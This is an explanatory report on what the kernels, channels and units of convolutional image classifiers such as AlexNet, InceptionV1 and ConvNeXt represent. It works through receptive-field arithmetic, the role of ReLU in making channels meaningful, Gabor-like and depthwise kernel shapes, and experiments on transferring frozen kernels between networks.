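# What the kernels and units of convolutional image classifiers represent

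## What are a kernel, a channel and a feature space?

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which applies a set of small learned filters at every position of the layer beneath it. The idea dates from around 1980 and became standard in computer vision after 2012. In that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, a network from the University of Toronto failed to include the right label in its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, now usually called AlexNet.

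A training procedure produced AlexNet's filters by adjusting the network's some 60 million numbers until it labeled most of 1.2 million photographs correctly. This doesn't tell us what any of those numbers, or any group of them, represents. Researchers have since reported filters in such networks that respond to edges, and deeper ones that respond to curves, fur or the heads of dogs. How much weight these reports deserve depends partly on exactly what they describe, which is hard to tell because different authors use "kernel", "filter", "neuron" and "feature" for different objects.

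### From pixels to feature maps

A colour image is an array of height × width × 3 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel. The values for each colour form a grid called a channel. A convolutional layer takes in a stack of channels and outputs another stack, often with more channels and fewer positions in each.

Write $x_c(i,j)$ for the value of input channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$. To produce output channel $k$, the layer computes

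$$z_k(i,j) = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_{k,c}(u,v)\; x_c(si+u,\; sj+v)$$

and then sets every negative result to zero:

$$a_k(i,j) = \max(0,\; z_k(i,j)).$$

The second step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The constant $b_k$ is the bias, and the stride $s$ is the number of positions the window moves between consecutive outputs.

The inner sum multiplies each weight in a small grid by the corresponding value in a patch of one input channel and adds the products. That grid, $w_{k,c}$, is a kernel, and it connects one input channel to one output channel. The sum over $c$ then adds the contributions of all the input channels. The kernels that feed output $k$, together with the bias $b_k$, make up a filter. The filter's output over the whole image is channel $k$. Its grid of values is a feature map, and a single number $a_k(i,j)$ in that grid is an activation. *A guide to convolution arithmetic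 for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives an example with two input maps and three output maps, which requires six kernels. The first output map is the first input map convolved with one kernel plus the second input map convolved with another.

A unit is a channel treated as one detector, wherever in the image it fires. When someone reports "a curve detector" in a network, they are making a claim about a unit.

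A one-dimensional example shows what the ReLU does. A kernel with weights 1, 0 and −1 and no bias outputs the left neighbour's value minus the right neighbour's. The output is zero where brightness is constant, positive at a left-to-right step from bright to dark, and negative at a step from dark to bright. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the channel responds only to steps from bright to dark. A network needs a second channel to detect steps from dark to bright.

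Published papers do not use these terms consistently. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton call whole filters "kernels". Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a widely used set of course notes, uses "filter" and "kernel" as synonyms and counts each activation as a separate neuron, while the Circuits articles, a series of studies of the network InceptionV1, use "neuron" for a unit. The distinction between a kernel and a filter matters when interpreting weights. In the first layer, the input channels are colours, so a filter's weights form a small picture. In deeper layers, a kernel only sets how strongly, and in what spatial arrangement, one channel contributes to another, so interpreting it requires knowing what both channels respond to.

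### The arithmetic of AlexNet's first layer

AlexNet's first layer applies 96 filters, each 11 × 11 × 3, to a 227 × 227 × 3 image with a stride of 4. Each filter fits in (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions along each side of the image, so the output is a 55 × 55 × 96 array. The 96 filters contain 288 kernels, three each, and produce 96 channels with 290,400 activations in total.

(Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton give the input as 224 × 224. As Stanford CS231n points out, this cannot be right as it stands, because (224 − 11)/4 + 1 is not a whole number. The notes guess at three extra pixels of padding that the paper omits.)

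Each filter has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights and one bias. The layer uses the same filter at every position, so the weights $w_{k,c}(u,v)$ in the formula do not depend on $(i,j)$. This is called weight sharing. The layer needs 96 × 364 = 34,944 parameters. If each of the 290,400 activations had its own weights and bias, it would need 105,705,600.

This saving depends on the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image, such as a horizontal edge, is probably worth detecting in other parts too. The assumption holds well enough for ordinary photographs, but it can fail for centred portraits, where eyes and hair appear in predictable places. According to the Stanford notes, designers commonly relax the sharing in such cases and let each region learn its own filters. Weight sharing also lets us treat an "edge detector" as a single unit. Without it, there would be 3,025 separate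 detectors, each of which might have learned something different.

### One axis per channel

At each position in AlexNet's first feature maps, the activations of all the channels form a list of 96 numbers. We can treat these as the coordinates of a point in a 96-dimensional space, called the layer's feature space, which has one axis for each channel. An image produces 3,025 points in this space, one for each of the 55 × 55 positions.

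The input image already has a space like this, in which a pixel's red, green and blue values are its coordinates. Brightness corresponds to a direction in this three-dimensional space, a weighted combination of all three axes. The contrast between red and green also corresponds to a direction, and no single colour channel represents either property. Later layers can also represent properties as directions that combine several channels. A direction is any weighted combination of a layer's channels, and a single channel is the special case in which all the weight falls on one axis. In this report, a feature is a property of the image, such as a curve at a certain angle, to which a unit or a direction responds.

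InceptionV1, a 2014 Google network, is the one whose units researchers have examined most closely. Its first five layers, conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b, have 64, 64, 192, 256 and 480 channels respectively. These 1,056 units belong to five separate spaces, one per layer, so the twentieth axis of one layer has no particular relation to the twentieth axis of the next.

Each filter defines one or more directions in the feature space of the layer before it. The layer conv2d1 uses 1 × 1 windows, so each of its filters is a list of 64 weights, one for each channel of conv2d0. Before the bias and ReLU, the filter measures how far a point lies along one direction in conv2d0's space. A filter in AlexNet's second layer has size 5 × 5 × 48, so it contains 25 directions in a 48-dimensional space, one for each cell of the window. (The depth is 48 rather than 96 because Krizhevsky, Sutskever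 and Hinton had to split the network over two graphics cards, and each second-layer filter takes input only from the half of the channels on its own card.) Even if every channel had a clear meaning, the next layer would rarely use one channel alone.

This feature space is different from the space of whole feature maps, which has an axis for every activation. For AlexNet's first layer, the space of whole feature maps has 290,400 dimensions, and an entire image is one point in it. If a photograph shifts four pixels to the right, which is one stride, that point moves far, since nearly every coordinate takes its neighbour's old value. In the 96-dimensional feature space, the cloud of points stays the same apart from the borders, and only the image positions attached to the points change. The 96-dimensional space is the right one for studying what a layer can tell apart, but studying where things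 are, or how they sit relative to each other, requires the larger space.

AlexNet's convolutional layers are followed by fully connected layers with 4,096 units each. These have no positions, so the distinction disappears. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton treated each image as one point in the last hidden layer and searched for the training images whose points were nearest to a given test image's point.

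### How much of the image a unit covers

A unit cannot respond to what lies outside its reach. The region of the input image that can affect a unit's value at one position is its receptive field, and its size follows from the windows and strides alone. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, build it up layer by layer. Start from $R_0 = 1$, a single pixel. If layer $l$ has a window of width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$, then

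$$R_l = R_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

The product is the distance, in input pixels, between neighbouring positions of the layer below. A window of width $k_l$ extends $k_l - 1$ steps past its first position, and each step adds that distance to the receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the same sum by working down from the output.

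For AlexNet, one also has to count the pooling layers. Each takes the largest value in a 3 × 3 window of a single channel, with a stride of 2.

| Layer | Window | Stride | Pixels per step in the layer below | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 19 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 51 |
| Pooling 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 67 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 99 |
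| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 131 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 163 |
| Pooling 5 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 195 |

The last figure agrees with the 195 pixels that Araujo, Norris and Sim list for their version of the network. A unit's field at any one position covers about 0.2 per cent of the image's area at the first convolution, 5 per cent at the second and roughly half at the fifth. A unit cannot respond to anything outside its field, so no channel in AlexNet's second layer can detect a dog's head that fills the frame, whatever its most striking examples look like.

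In later networks, receptive field size hardly limits the top layers. Araujo, Norris and Sim give receptive fields of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and over 3,000 for Inception-ResNet-v2, and they note that in the most recent networks they list, the field usually covers the whole image. In networks with parallel branches, the field of a layer's output as a whole is that of the branch with the largest field. Individual channels in the same layer can have fields of different sizes, as in InceptionV1, where some branches use 5 × 5 windows and others 1 × 1.

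All of this gives the outer boundary of what can matter. Within the boundary, pixels count very unequally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the unit's output with respect to that pixel: how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. They call the region where this influence is more than negligible the effective receptive field. (Terms collide here too. Le and Borji use "effective receptive field" for the full theoretical region, and the Stanford notes use "receptive field" for the size of a single filter.)

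The reason for the inequality is a matter of counting routes. Take a stack of layers in one dimension, each with a window of two positions, all weights equal to one, and no ReLU. After ten layers a unit covers eleven pixels. The pixel at either end can reach the unit by one route only. The pixel in the middle can reach it by 252, because the number of routes to each pixel is a binomial coefficient. As layers accumulate, these counts approach the bell shape of a Gaussian curve. For $n$ layers with windows of width $k$ and equal weights, its standard deviation is

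$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}},$$

and the full field is $n(k-1)+1$ pixels wide. With windows of three, going from 5 layers to 20 widens the full field from 11 pixels to 41, but the standard deviation only goes from about 1.8 pixels to 3.7. The effective field grows with the square root of depth, and as a share of the full field it shrinks. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) reaches the same square-root law by treating each layer as one step of diffusion, in which a pixel's intensity spreads evenly over its neighbourhood.

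Luo and colleagues extend the result from equal weights to random weights and then, under some independence assumptions that real networks do not strictly satisfy, to ReLUs. In simulations, the effective field grew with depth to the power 0.56, close to the theoretical prediction of 0.5. They also examined two trained networks. One was a residual network for images of 32 × 32 pixels. Its theoretical field was 74 pixels wide, but its effective field did not fill the image. The other network labelled the regions of street scenes and had a theoretical field of 505 × 505 pixels. Its effective field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and nearly 150 after it, when it covered about 7 per cent of the theoretical area.

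Neither network was an ImageNet classifier, so the exact proportions may not carry over to AlexNet or InceptionV1. The route-counting argument does carry over, at least as a tendency, though striding, pooling and, evidently, training all enlarge the effective field. A derivative also captures only the effect of small changes to a pixel, so it doesn't show what would happen if the whole periphery of an image were replaced. Still, when a deep unit appears to respond to something, the cause is most likely to be in the middle of its field.

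### Why the axes might be special

Nothing described so far makes the channels special. A point in feature space stays the same whichever axes we use to describe it, so the 96 channels of AlexNet's first layer may be no more meaningful than any other 96 directions. Whether they are more meaningful depends on the ReLU.

Suppose first that the network had none. Let $x(p)$ be the vector of a layer's channels at position $p$. The next layer computes

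$$z(q) = b + \sum_{\delta} W_\delta\, x(q+\delta),$$

where $\delta$ runs over the cells of the window and each $W_\delta$ is a matrix of weights. Now take any invertible matrix $M$ and replace every $x(p)$ by $Mx(p)$, so that each new channel is a mixture of the old ones. One can make the replacement by multiplying the weights and biases of the layer that produces $x$ by $M$. If one also replaces each $W_\delta$ by $W_\delta M^{-1}$, the two changes cancel and $z$ comes out exactly as before. The result is a second network with different weights, different channels and the same output on every image. Since $M$ was arbitrary, there are infinitely many such networks. Nothing in what they compute would favour one set of channels over another, and to ask what channel 17 represents would be like asking which way is "really" north-east on a map without a compass.

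A ReLU between the layers blocks the trick. It acts on each channel separately, so applying it before mixing the channels can give a different result from applying it after. If two channels have values 1 and −1, the ReLU gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives about (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. No choice of weights in the next layer can undo the difference for all inputs.

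The invertible matrices $M$ for which $\max(0, Mz) = M\max(0,z)$ for every $z$ are those that only reorder the channels and multiply each by a positive constant, without mixing them. The equality requires that $M$ have no negative entries and at most one positive entry in each row. If a row had two, a large negative value in one channel would cancel a positive value in the other before the ReLU, but not after it. Max-pooling also works on one channel at a time, and for much the same reason, mixing channels before it generally gives a different result from mixing them after it.

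Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton chose the ReLU because they found that networks with it train several times faster than equivalent networks with the older, S-shaped tanh function. This choice had the unintended side effect of making the channels a distinguished set of axes.

The argument gives a reason to look at single channels before arbitrary directions. It shows that the axes matter to the computation, but not that training places one recognisable feature on each axis. Each filter in the next layer can still use any weighted combination of channels, and a network might spread a feature over many channels or represent more features than it has channels (superposition). Experiments are needed to determine whether units are more interpretable than other directions, for example by rotating the axes and checking whether interpretability falls.

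### Edges, motifs, parts, objects

The usual account of the features in these spaces comes from a review of deep learning by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015). They write that the learned features in the first layer typically represent edges at particular orientations and places. The second layer typically detects small arrangements of edges, called motifs, such as corners, even when the edges shift slightly. The third may combine motifs into larger groups that match parts of familiar objects, and later layers would then detect objects as combinations of these parts. The wording becomes more tentative for deeper layers, from "typically" to "may" to "would", but retellings tend to leave out these qualifiers.

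Le and Borji trace the idea of a hierarchy of feature detectors to the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from the visual cortex of cats and published their best-known paper on it in 1962. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that early stages of the cortex detect local features and that later stages progressively combine these into more complex patterns. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima used this idea to design a neural network, the neocognitron. According to lecture slides from Georgia Tech, it alternates layers of "simple cells", whose parameters can change, with layers of "complex cells", which pool the results. The lower half of AlexNet has much the same layout, with convolution in place of simple cells and pooling in place of complex cells. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton write that neuroscientists and psychologists had proposed hierarchies of feature detectors but "had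 no idea how such a hierarchy could be learned" until the 1980s, when backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the final error, provided a way.

This ancestry affects what counts as evidence. Designers who had the hierarchy in mind built local windows, pooling and growing receptive fields into the architecture. Deeper units would therefore respond to larger regions even in a network with random weights, so this property does not confirm that the network learned such a hierarchy. Edge filters followed by corner detectors would be better evidence, because the weights that form them come from training. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported that removing any one of AlexNet's convolutional layers made it less accurate, although each holds no more than 1 per cent of the parameters. This indicates that depth matters, but not what the layers use it for.

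The receptive fields in the table are compatible with the standard account, but equally compatible with others. In the standard account, 11 pixels is enough for an edge, 51 for a motif or a small part, and 163 for many whole objects. But a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer that fires for dogs might depend on the arrangement of eyes, snout and ears, as in the standard account, or only on a patch of fur near the centre of its receptive field. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton also don't specify whether a feature in a layer is one channel or a direction across many, so their account could be right about the layers and still wrong about the units.

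## Which kernels can be read directly from their weights?

In a network like AlexNet, one can read kernels directly only in the first layer, where the inputs are pixel colours. Newer networks such as ConvNeXt (2022) use depthwise convolutions, in which each spatial kernel filters only one channel. The kernel's weights describe one operation on that channel's map, such as blurring it or subtracting the left side from the right. One can read that operation at any depth, even without knowing what the channel responds to.

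### A first-layer filter is a picture of its best patch

Put the 363 values of one patch of AlexNet's input into a vector $x$, and the 363 weights of a filter into a vector $w$. Before the ReLU, the filter's output for that patch is

$$z = b + w\cdot x = b + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\alpha ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two vectors. Now compare only patches with the same norm $r$. The bias and both norms are then constant, so $z$ depends on the angle alone. It is largest when $\cos\alpha = 1$, and only one patch achieves this:

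$$x^* = r\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

The weights, displayed as a coloured 11 × 11 image, therefore show the patch with the largest response, up to a scale factor.

Without the fixed norm there would be no best patch, because doubling the contrast of a patch doubles $w\cdot x$. Many other patches also produce a strong response, because adding any pattern at right angles to $w$ leaves $z$ unchanged. Each filter has 362 independent patterns of this kind, and the picture of the filter does not show them.

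Negative weights also need care to interpret. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton subtracted the average of the training images from AlexNet's inputs, so a negative input is darker than average. In the usual display, mid-grey stands for a weight near zero.

The same algebra holds in deeper layers, but there $x^*$ is a stack of channel activations rather than an image.

AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters are mostly of two kinds. Some are striped patches at various angles and widths, and the others are coloured blobs or pairs of contrasting colours. The striped ones resemble Gabor functions, which neuroscientists had already used to describe cells in the visual cortex. A Gabor function is a wave under a bell-shaped envelope:

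$$g(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\psi\right),$$

$$x' = x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta,\qquad y'=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta .$$

Here $\theta$ sets the orientation, $\lambda$ the width of the stripes, $\sigma$ the size of the envelope and $\gamma$ its elongation. The phase $\psi$ determines where the stripes fall within the envelope. At 0 degrees the function has a light bar in the middle with dark flanks, and at 90 degrees it has a dark side and a light side, like an edge. Adding 180 degrees to the phase reverses the sign of every weight.

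Colour-contrast filters have positive weights for one colour and negative weights for a roughly complementary one, such as blue and yellow. Some compare the colours on two sides of the patch, and others compare them at the same place.

AlexNet's first-layer filters were divided between two graphics cards, with 48 on each. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report that the filters on one card were largely indifferent to colour, while those on the other were largely specific to it. This happened in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, although the cards could swap roles. The researchers attribute the split to the restricted connections between the cards. This restriction, made to limit traffic between the cards, therefore also affected which features fed the same second-layer filters.

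InceptionV1's first layer contains the same two families, but with irregular stripes and impure colours. This is probably because the training signal reached the early layers poorly, as the network predates batch normalization and other methods that made deep networks easier to train. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but a later version with batch normalization has crisper filters.

### What an edge filter computes

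A smaller example shows what "edge detector" means in practice. Take the kernel

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

with no bias, and place it over a vertical edge with brightness 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Each row contributes 1 − 0 = 1, so the output is 3. For the reversed edge, with the light side on the left, the output is −3, which the ReLU sets to 0. Areas of uniform brightness give 0, and so does a horizontal edge of any contrast.

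A diagonal edge of contrast 10 has pixel rows (0, 0, 10), (0, 10, 10) and (10, 10, 10). These rows contribute 10, 10 and 0 to the kernel's response, for a total of 20. The kernel labeled a vertical-edge detector therefore responds almost seven times as strongly to this diagonal edge as to a faint vertical one.

This is consistent with the result about the best patch, which compared patches of equal norm. After we subtract each patch's mean brightness, which cannot change the output because the weights sum to zero, the cosine between the kernel and the diagonal patch is about 0.58, compared with 1 for the vertical edge if its middle column has a brightness halfway between the two sides. The diagonal edge is a much poorer match but has ten times the contrast. The activation combines the quality of the match with the strength of the pattern. An output of 3 could come from a perfect vertical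 edge of contrast 1, a diagonal edge of contrast 1.5, or a single dot of brightness 3 on the right. A later layer cannot separate match from strength using that one number, and can do better only by comparing several channels. "Edge detector" is shorthand for a filter whose best patch is an edge.

The reversed edge shows something else. The ReLU discards half of what the filter measures, and a network can recover it by learning a second filter with the opposite weights. Write $z$ for the output of the first filter. Then the second one gives $-z$, and

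$$\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z,\qquad \max(0,z)+\max(0,-z)=\lvert z\rvert .$$

The next layer can therefore recover the signed value by subtracting one channel from the other, or the edge's strength regardless of its direction by adding them. In InceptionV1 and other vision networks, Gabor filters nearly always come in such opposite-sign pairs.

Some units in InceptionV1's second layer, conv2d1, have positive weights for several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including pairs of opposites. These complex Gabor units respond to an edge whichever side is dark, and their response depends less on the edge's exact position. In our small example, adding the responses of the kernel and its opposite gives 3 for both vertical edges.

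The tolerance for position comes from using several phases. As a striped pattern slides across the window, a Gabor filter of phase $\psi$ outputs roughly $\cos(\varphi-\psi)$, where $\varphi$ is the position of the stripes in their cycle. With a ReLU, a single filter outputs zero for half of each cycle. But the outputs of four such filters, with phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, add up to $\lvert\cos\varphi\rvert+\lvert\sin\varphi\rvert$, which stays between 1 and about 1.41. The real units have less regular weights, and a pooling step between the two layers also adds some tolerance. The units resemble the complex cells of the visual cortex.

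### Why training arrives at such filters

Nobody put Gabor functions into AlexNet. The best-known account of why they appear is older than the network and comes from a model of the visual cortex. Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996) asked which set of patterns would describe natural scenes most economically. They wrote each small patch $I$ of a photograph as a weighted sum of learned patterns $\phi_i$ with coefficients $a_i$, and looked for patterns that minimize

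$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i).$$

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the patch. The second uses a function such as $S(a)=\lvert a\rvert$ to penalize active coefficients, so that only a few are active for each patch. The procedure alternates between finding the best coefficients for the current patterns and adjusting the patterns. Most of the resulting patterns were localized, oriented stripes, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex.

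Without the penalty on active coefficients, the patterns that minimize reconstruction error for a given number of patterns are the principal components of the patches, which are waves that spread over the whole patch. The penalty favors edge-shaped patterns because of how contours are distributed in photographs. Photographs contain many contours, but most small patches contain few or none. An edge-shaped pattern can represent a contour with one active coefficient, while spread-out waves would need many.

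This account explains why edges are an efficient way to represent photographs, but it doesn't quite explain AlexNet, whose training objective contained neither a rebuilding error nor a penalty on active coefficients. The training task evidently matters too. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) describes an AlexNet trained without human labels to predict which cluster of similar images a photograph belonged to. When it was trained on raw colour images, most of its first-layer filters captured only colour. Edge-like filters dominated when the images were first passed through a Sobel filter, which extracts brightness differences and is closely related to the 3 × 3 kernel above. Training on natural images is therefore not enough to guarantee a layer of Gabor filters. Contours are useful for naming objects, and the AlexNet trained with labels learned to detect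 them without Sobel filtering.

### Depthwise kernels fall into a few shapes

A depthwise separable convolution divides the work of an ordinary layer into two steps. The depthwise step gives each channel a kernel of its own, and the pointwise step mixes the channels separately at each position:

$$y_c = K_c * x_c,\qquad z_k=\sum_c W_{k,c}\,y_c .$$

With 96 input channels, 96 output channels and 7 × 7 windows, an ordinary layer needs 49 × 96² = 451,584 weights, while the divided version needs 49 × 96 + 96² = 13,920. Designers adopted the divided version for this saving, but it also puts all of the layer's spatial structure into 96 grids that a person can look at.

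Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, examined trained kernels from 15 families of ImageNet networks. To the eye, ordinary kernels from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet had no discernible structure beyond the early layers. Depthwise kernels from MobileNetV3, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt V2 showed the same few patterns again and again, down to the last layers. (The researchers left out the first layers of the depthwise networks, which are ordinary convolutions and contain the familiar Gabor-like filters.)

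To sort the depthwise kernels, the researchers collected more than a million of size 5 × 5 and more than a million of size 7 × 7. They subtracted each kernel's mean, scaled it to unit length, and trained one autoencoder for each size. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. These autoencoders compressed each kernel to a single number between 0 and 1. The researchers then rebuilt kernels from numbers across that range, which gave a continuous spectrum of shapes, and marked and named the ten most prominent patterns by hand.

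The commonest pattern looks like a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bell minus a wider one:

$$D(x,y)=G_{\sigma_1}(x,y)-G_{\sigma_2}(x,y),\qquad \sigma_1<\sigma_2 .$$

The pattern $D$ has a positive centre and a negative surround, and neuroscientists use it as a model of cells in the retina. Its negative, $-D$, is also common. Other kernels are first derivatives of $D$, which subtract one side of the window from the other, or, more rarely, second derivatives. The remaining patterns are crosses with positive or negative centres. Their origin is unclear, although the sum of a horizontal and a vertical Gaussian ridge approximates their shape.

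The researchers counted a 7 × 7 kernel as classified if its cosine with some shape in the spectrum was at least 0.7. They classified 97 per cent of the kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, 95 per cent in ConvNeXt Tiny, 81 per cent in HorNet Tiny and 57 per cent in ConvMixer. A kernel of pure noise would almost never pass, so the patterns are real. The criterion is still loose, because when kernels have their means removed, a shape with a cosine of 0.7 accounts for only about half (0.7² = 0.49) of the variation among a kernel's weights.

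Babaiee and colleagues also suggest that better networks have more regular kernels, but their own figures are mixed. The huge version of ConvNeXt V2 was more accurate than the tiny version trained on the same 1,000 categories (86.3 per cent compared with 83.0), but only 82 per cent of the huge version's kernels fitted.

The mix of shapes varies with layer depth and network design. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, centre-surround patterns dominate the early layers and crosses dominate the later ones, making up nearly all the recognizable kernels in the last layer. EfficientNet-B4 has few crosses, but one of its layers is full of off-centre squares, and retraining the network from two other random starting points produced similar concentrations. The autoencoder worked poorly on 3 × 3 kernels. A simpler method, clustering MobileNetV3's kernels into ten groups, again produced centre-surround and first-derivative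 shapes, but this is less impressive because each kernel has only nine weights.

### Moving kernels between networks

If the same shapes occur everywhere, a network should be able to use kernels that another network learned for a different purpose. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) proposes that general sets of depthwise kernels exist for visual data, and that training tends towards them regardless of dataset, task or architecture.

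Babaiee and colleagues first repeated an experiment that Jason Yosinski and colleagues published in 2014. The experiment trains a network on ImageNet's man-made categories, copies its first $n$ layers into a new network, freezes them, and trains the rest on the natural categories. In the 2014 network, accuracy fell as more of the deep layers were copied, and researchers widely concluded that deep filters are specialized for their task. Babaiee and colleagues copied only the depthwise kernels of a ConvNeXt Tiny. Accuracy on the natural categories was 86.9 per cent both with the network's own kernels and with all of them copied. Shuffling the copied kernels randomly across the layers lowered it only to 86.2 per cent. Using just the kernels of the first three layers, repeated throughout the network, gave 86.9 per cent.

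In further experiments with the smaller ConvNeXt Femto and six datasets, the choice of frozen kernels affected accuracy. Larger source datasets generally produced better kernels, whether or not their subject was similar. For a fair comparison, the baseline network received frozen kernels from an earlier network trained on the same dataset. On 75,000 food photographs, this baseline reached 87.3 per cent. Frozen kernels from a network trained on about 4,000 photographs of cats and dogs lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and kernels learned from about 2,000 flower photographs lowered it by 8.2. On the cats and dogs, kernels learned from food raised accuracy from 52.4 per cent to 61.9, and kernels learned from hand-drawn sketches raised it to 63.9, more than those from ImageNet did. Copying kernels across both subject and architecture also worked, with kernels from a HorNet trained on food giving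 55.5 per cent on the cats and dogs.

Freezing the pointwise weights, by contrast, reduced accuracy well below that of an ordinarily trained network on five of the six datasets, even when the weights came from a network trained on the same images. On the food photographs, accuracy fell from 87.6 to 63.6 per cent. Specialized knowledge in the pointwise weights can't explain why a network does badly with weights learned from its own dataset. Babaiee and colleagues suspect an optimization problem, in which pointwise weights adapt closely to the layers around them and new layers then have trouble adapting to the frozen weights.

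When the same researchers copied and froze all 49 of ResNet-50's convolutional layers, including their channel mixing, the network kept 92.5 per cent of its original accuracy on the natural categories. Smaller ResNets kept much less. Channel mixing can therefore also transfer between the two halves of ImageNet, at least in a large network trained with modern methods.

### Eight filters and their idealized forms

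In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) later reduced the set of shapes to eight. They took candidate shapes from an autoencoder's spectrum and replaced each kernel in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the closest match of the form $af+b$, where $f$ is a candidate and the numbers $a$ and $b$ are chosen for that kernel. Then they repeatedly deleted the candidate whose removal lowered accuracy least. Accuracy stayed stable down to eight candidates and dropped sharply below that. Since $a$ can be negative, one candidate covers both a shape and its opposite.

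Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, fitted these eight shapes with formulas from scale-space theory, a branch of computer vision that derives suitable image filters from symmetry requirements. Every formula starts from a discrete version of the Gaussian bell, which in one dimension is

$$T(n;\sigma)=e^{-\sigma^2}I_n(\sigma^2),$$

where $I_n$ is a modified Bessel function. The two-dimensional bell is the product of a horizontal and a vertical one. The other shapes come from taking differences of it:

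| Idealized shape | Filters | Kernels of this type in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Small Gaussian bell | 1 | 4,176 |
| Sharpening: the centre minus its surroundings | 1 | 915 |
| Difference between the two neighbours of a cell, horizontal or vertical | 2 | 859 |
| Difference between a cell and one neighbour, in four directions | 4 | 674 |

About 63 per cent of the network's 6,624 depthwise kernels thus come closest to a plain, very narrow bell. At the fitted width of about 0.6 cells, the central cell holds about half of the total weight. Apart from the scaling and the constant $b$, such a kernel just blurs its channel slightly. Most channels in a layer undergo only modest spatial processing.

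The difference filters all follow the horizontal and vertical axes, unlike AlexNet's Gabor filters, which have many orientations. Two directions can be enough, because the derivative in any direction $\varphi$ is a weighted sum of the two:

$$\partial_\varphi=\cos\varphi\,\partial_x+\sin\varphi\,\partial_y .$$

The one-sided differences can also be combined to measure curvature. Subtracting "this cell minus its left neighbour" from "right neighbour minus this cell" gives the second difference. Lindeberg and colleagues caution that no depthwise layer computes these sums directly. Each kernel filters a different channel and the pointwise step mixes the results, so the identities describe only what the kernels make possible together.

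The formulas were tested by substituting the idealized filters into ConvNeXt V2 Tiny and measuring its accuracy on ImageNet. Each figure from training is an average of three runs.

| Depthwise kernels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Learned in the usual way | 82.79 |
| Eight master key filters, frozen during training | 82.70 |
| Eight idealized filters, frozen during training | 82.55 |
| Eight idealized filters, with widths learned in training | 82.61 |
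| Eight idealized filters, put into a finished network without retraining | 65.70 |

Two features of the set-up help explain why the loss was only a quarter of a percentage point. The remaining weights started from values learned in an earlier stage, when a network with ordinary learned kernels was trained to fill in hidden parts of images. A fully trained network was also used to decide which of the eight filters each channel should get. The experiment shows that eight filters are enough when it is already known which channels should get which filter.

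In the last row of the table, a finished network loses about 17 points when its kernels are replaced with the idealized shapes, so its other weights had adapted to details that those shapes leave out. Anyone explaining that particular network cannot dismiss these details as noise, even though another network could be trained to work without them.

### Ordinary kernels and fixed kernels

The evidence for ordinary convolutions is weaker. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, collected 1,464,797,156 kernels of size 3 × 3 from 647 public networks, which covered 11 tasks and 71 datasets. They divided each kernel by its largest absolute weight and expressed it as a combination of nine principal components. To compare two groups of kernels, they measured how far the distributions $P_i$ and $Q_i$ of each component's coefficients diverged, and weighted the result by the share of variance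 $\hat a_i$ that the component explains:

$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_i \hat a_i\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}(P_i\,\Vert\,Q_i).$$

KL here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, in a symmetric form.

The distributions differed little between tasks or kinds of image, including medical scans, with a few outliers such as networks that evaluate generated images. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute most of the remaining differences to degenerate layers, where many kernels are close to zero or nearly identical. In about a tenth of all layers, more than half of the kernels were practically zero.

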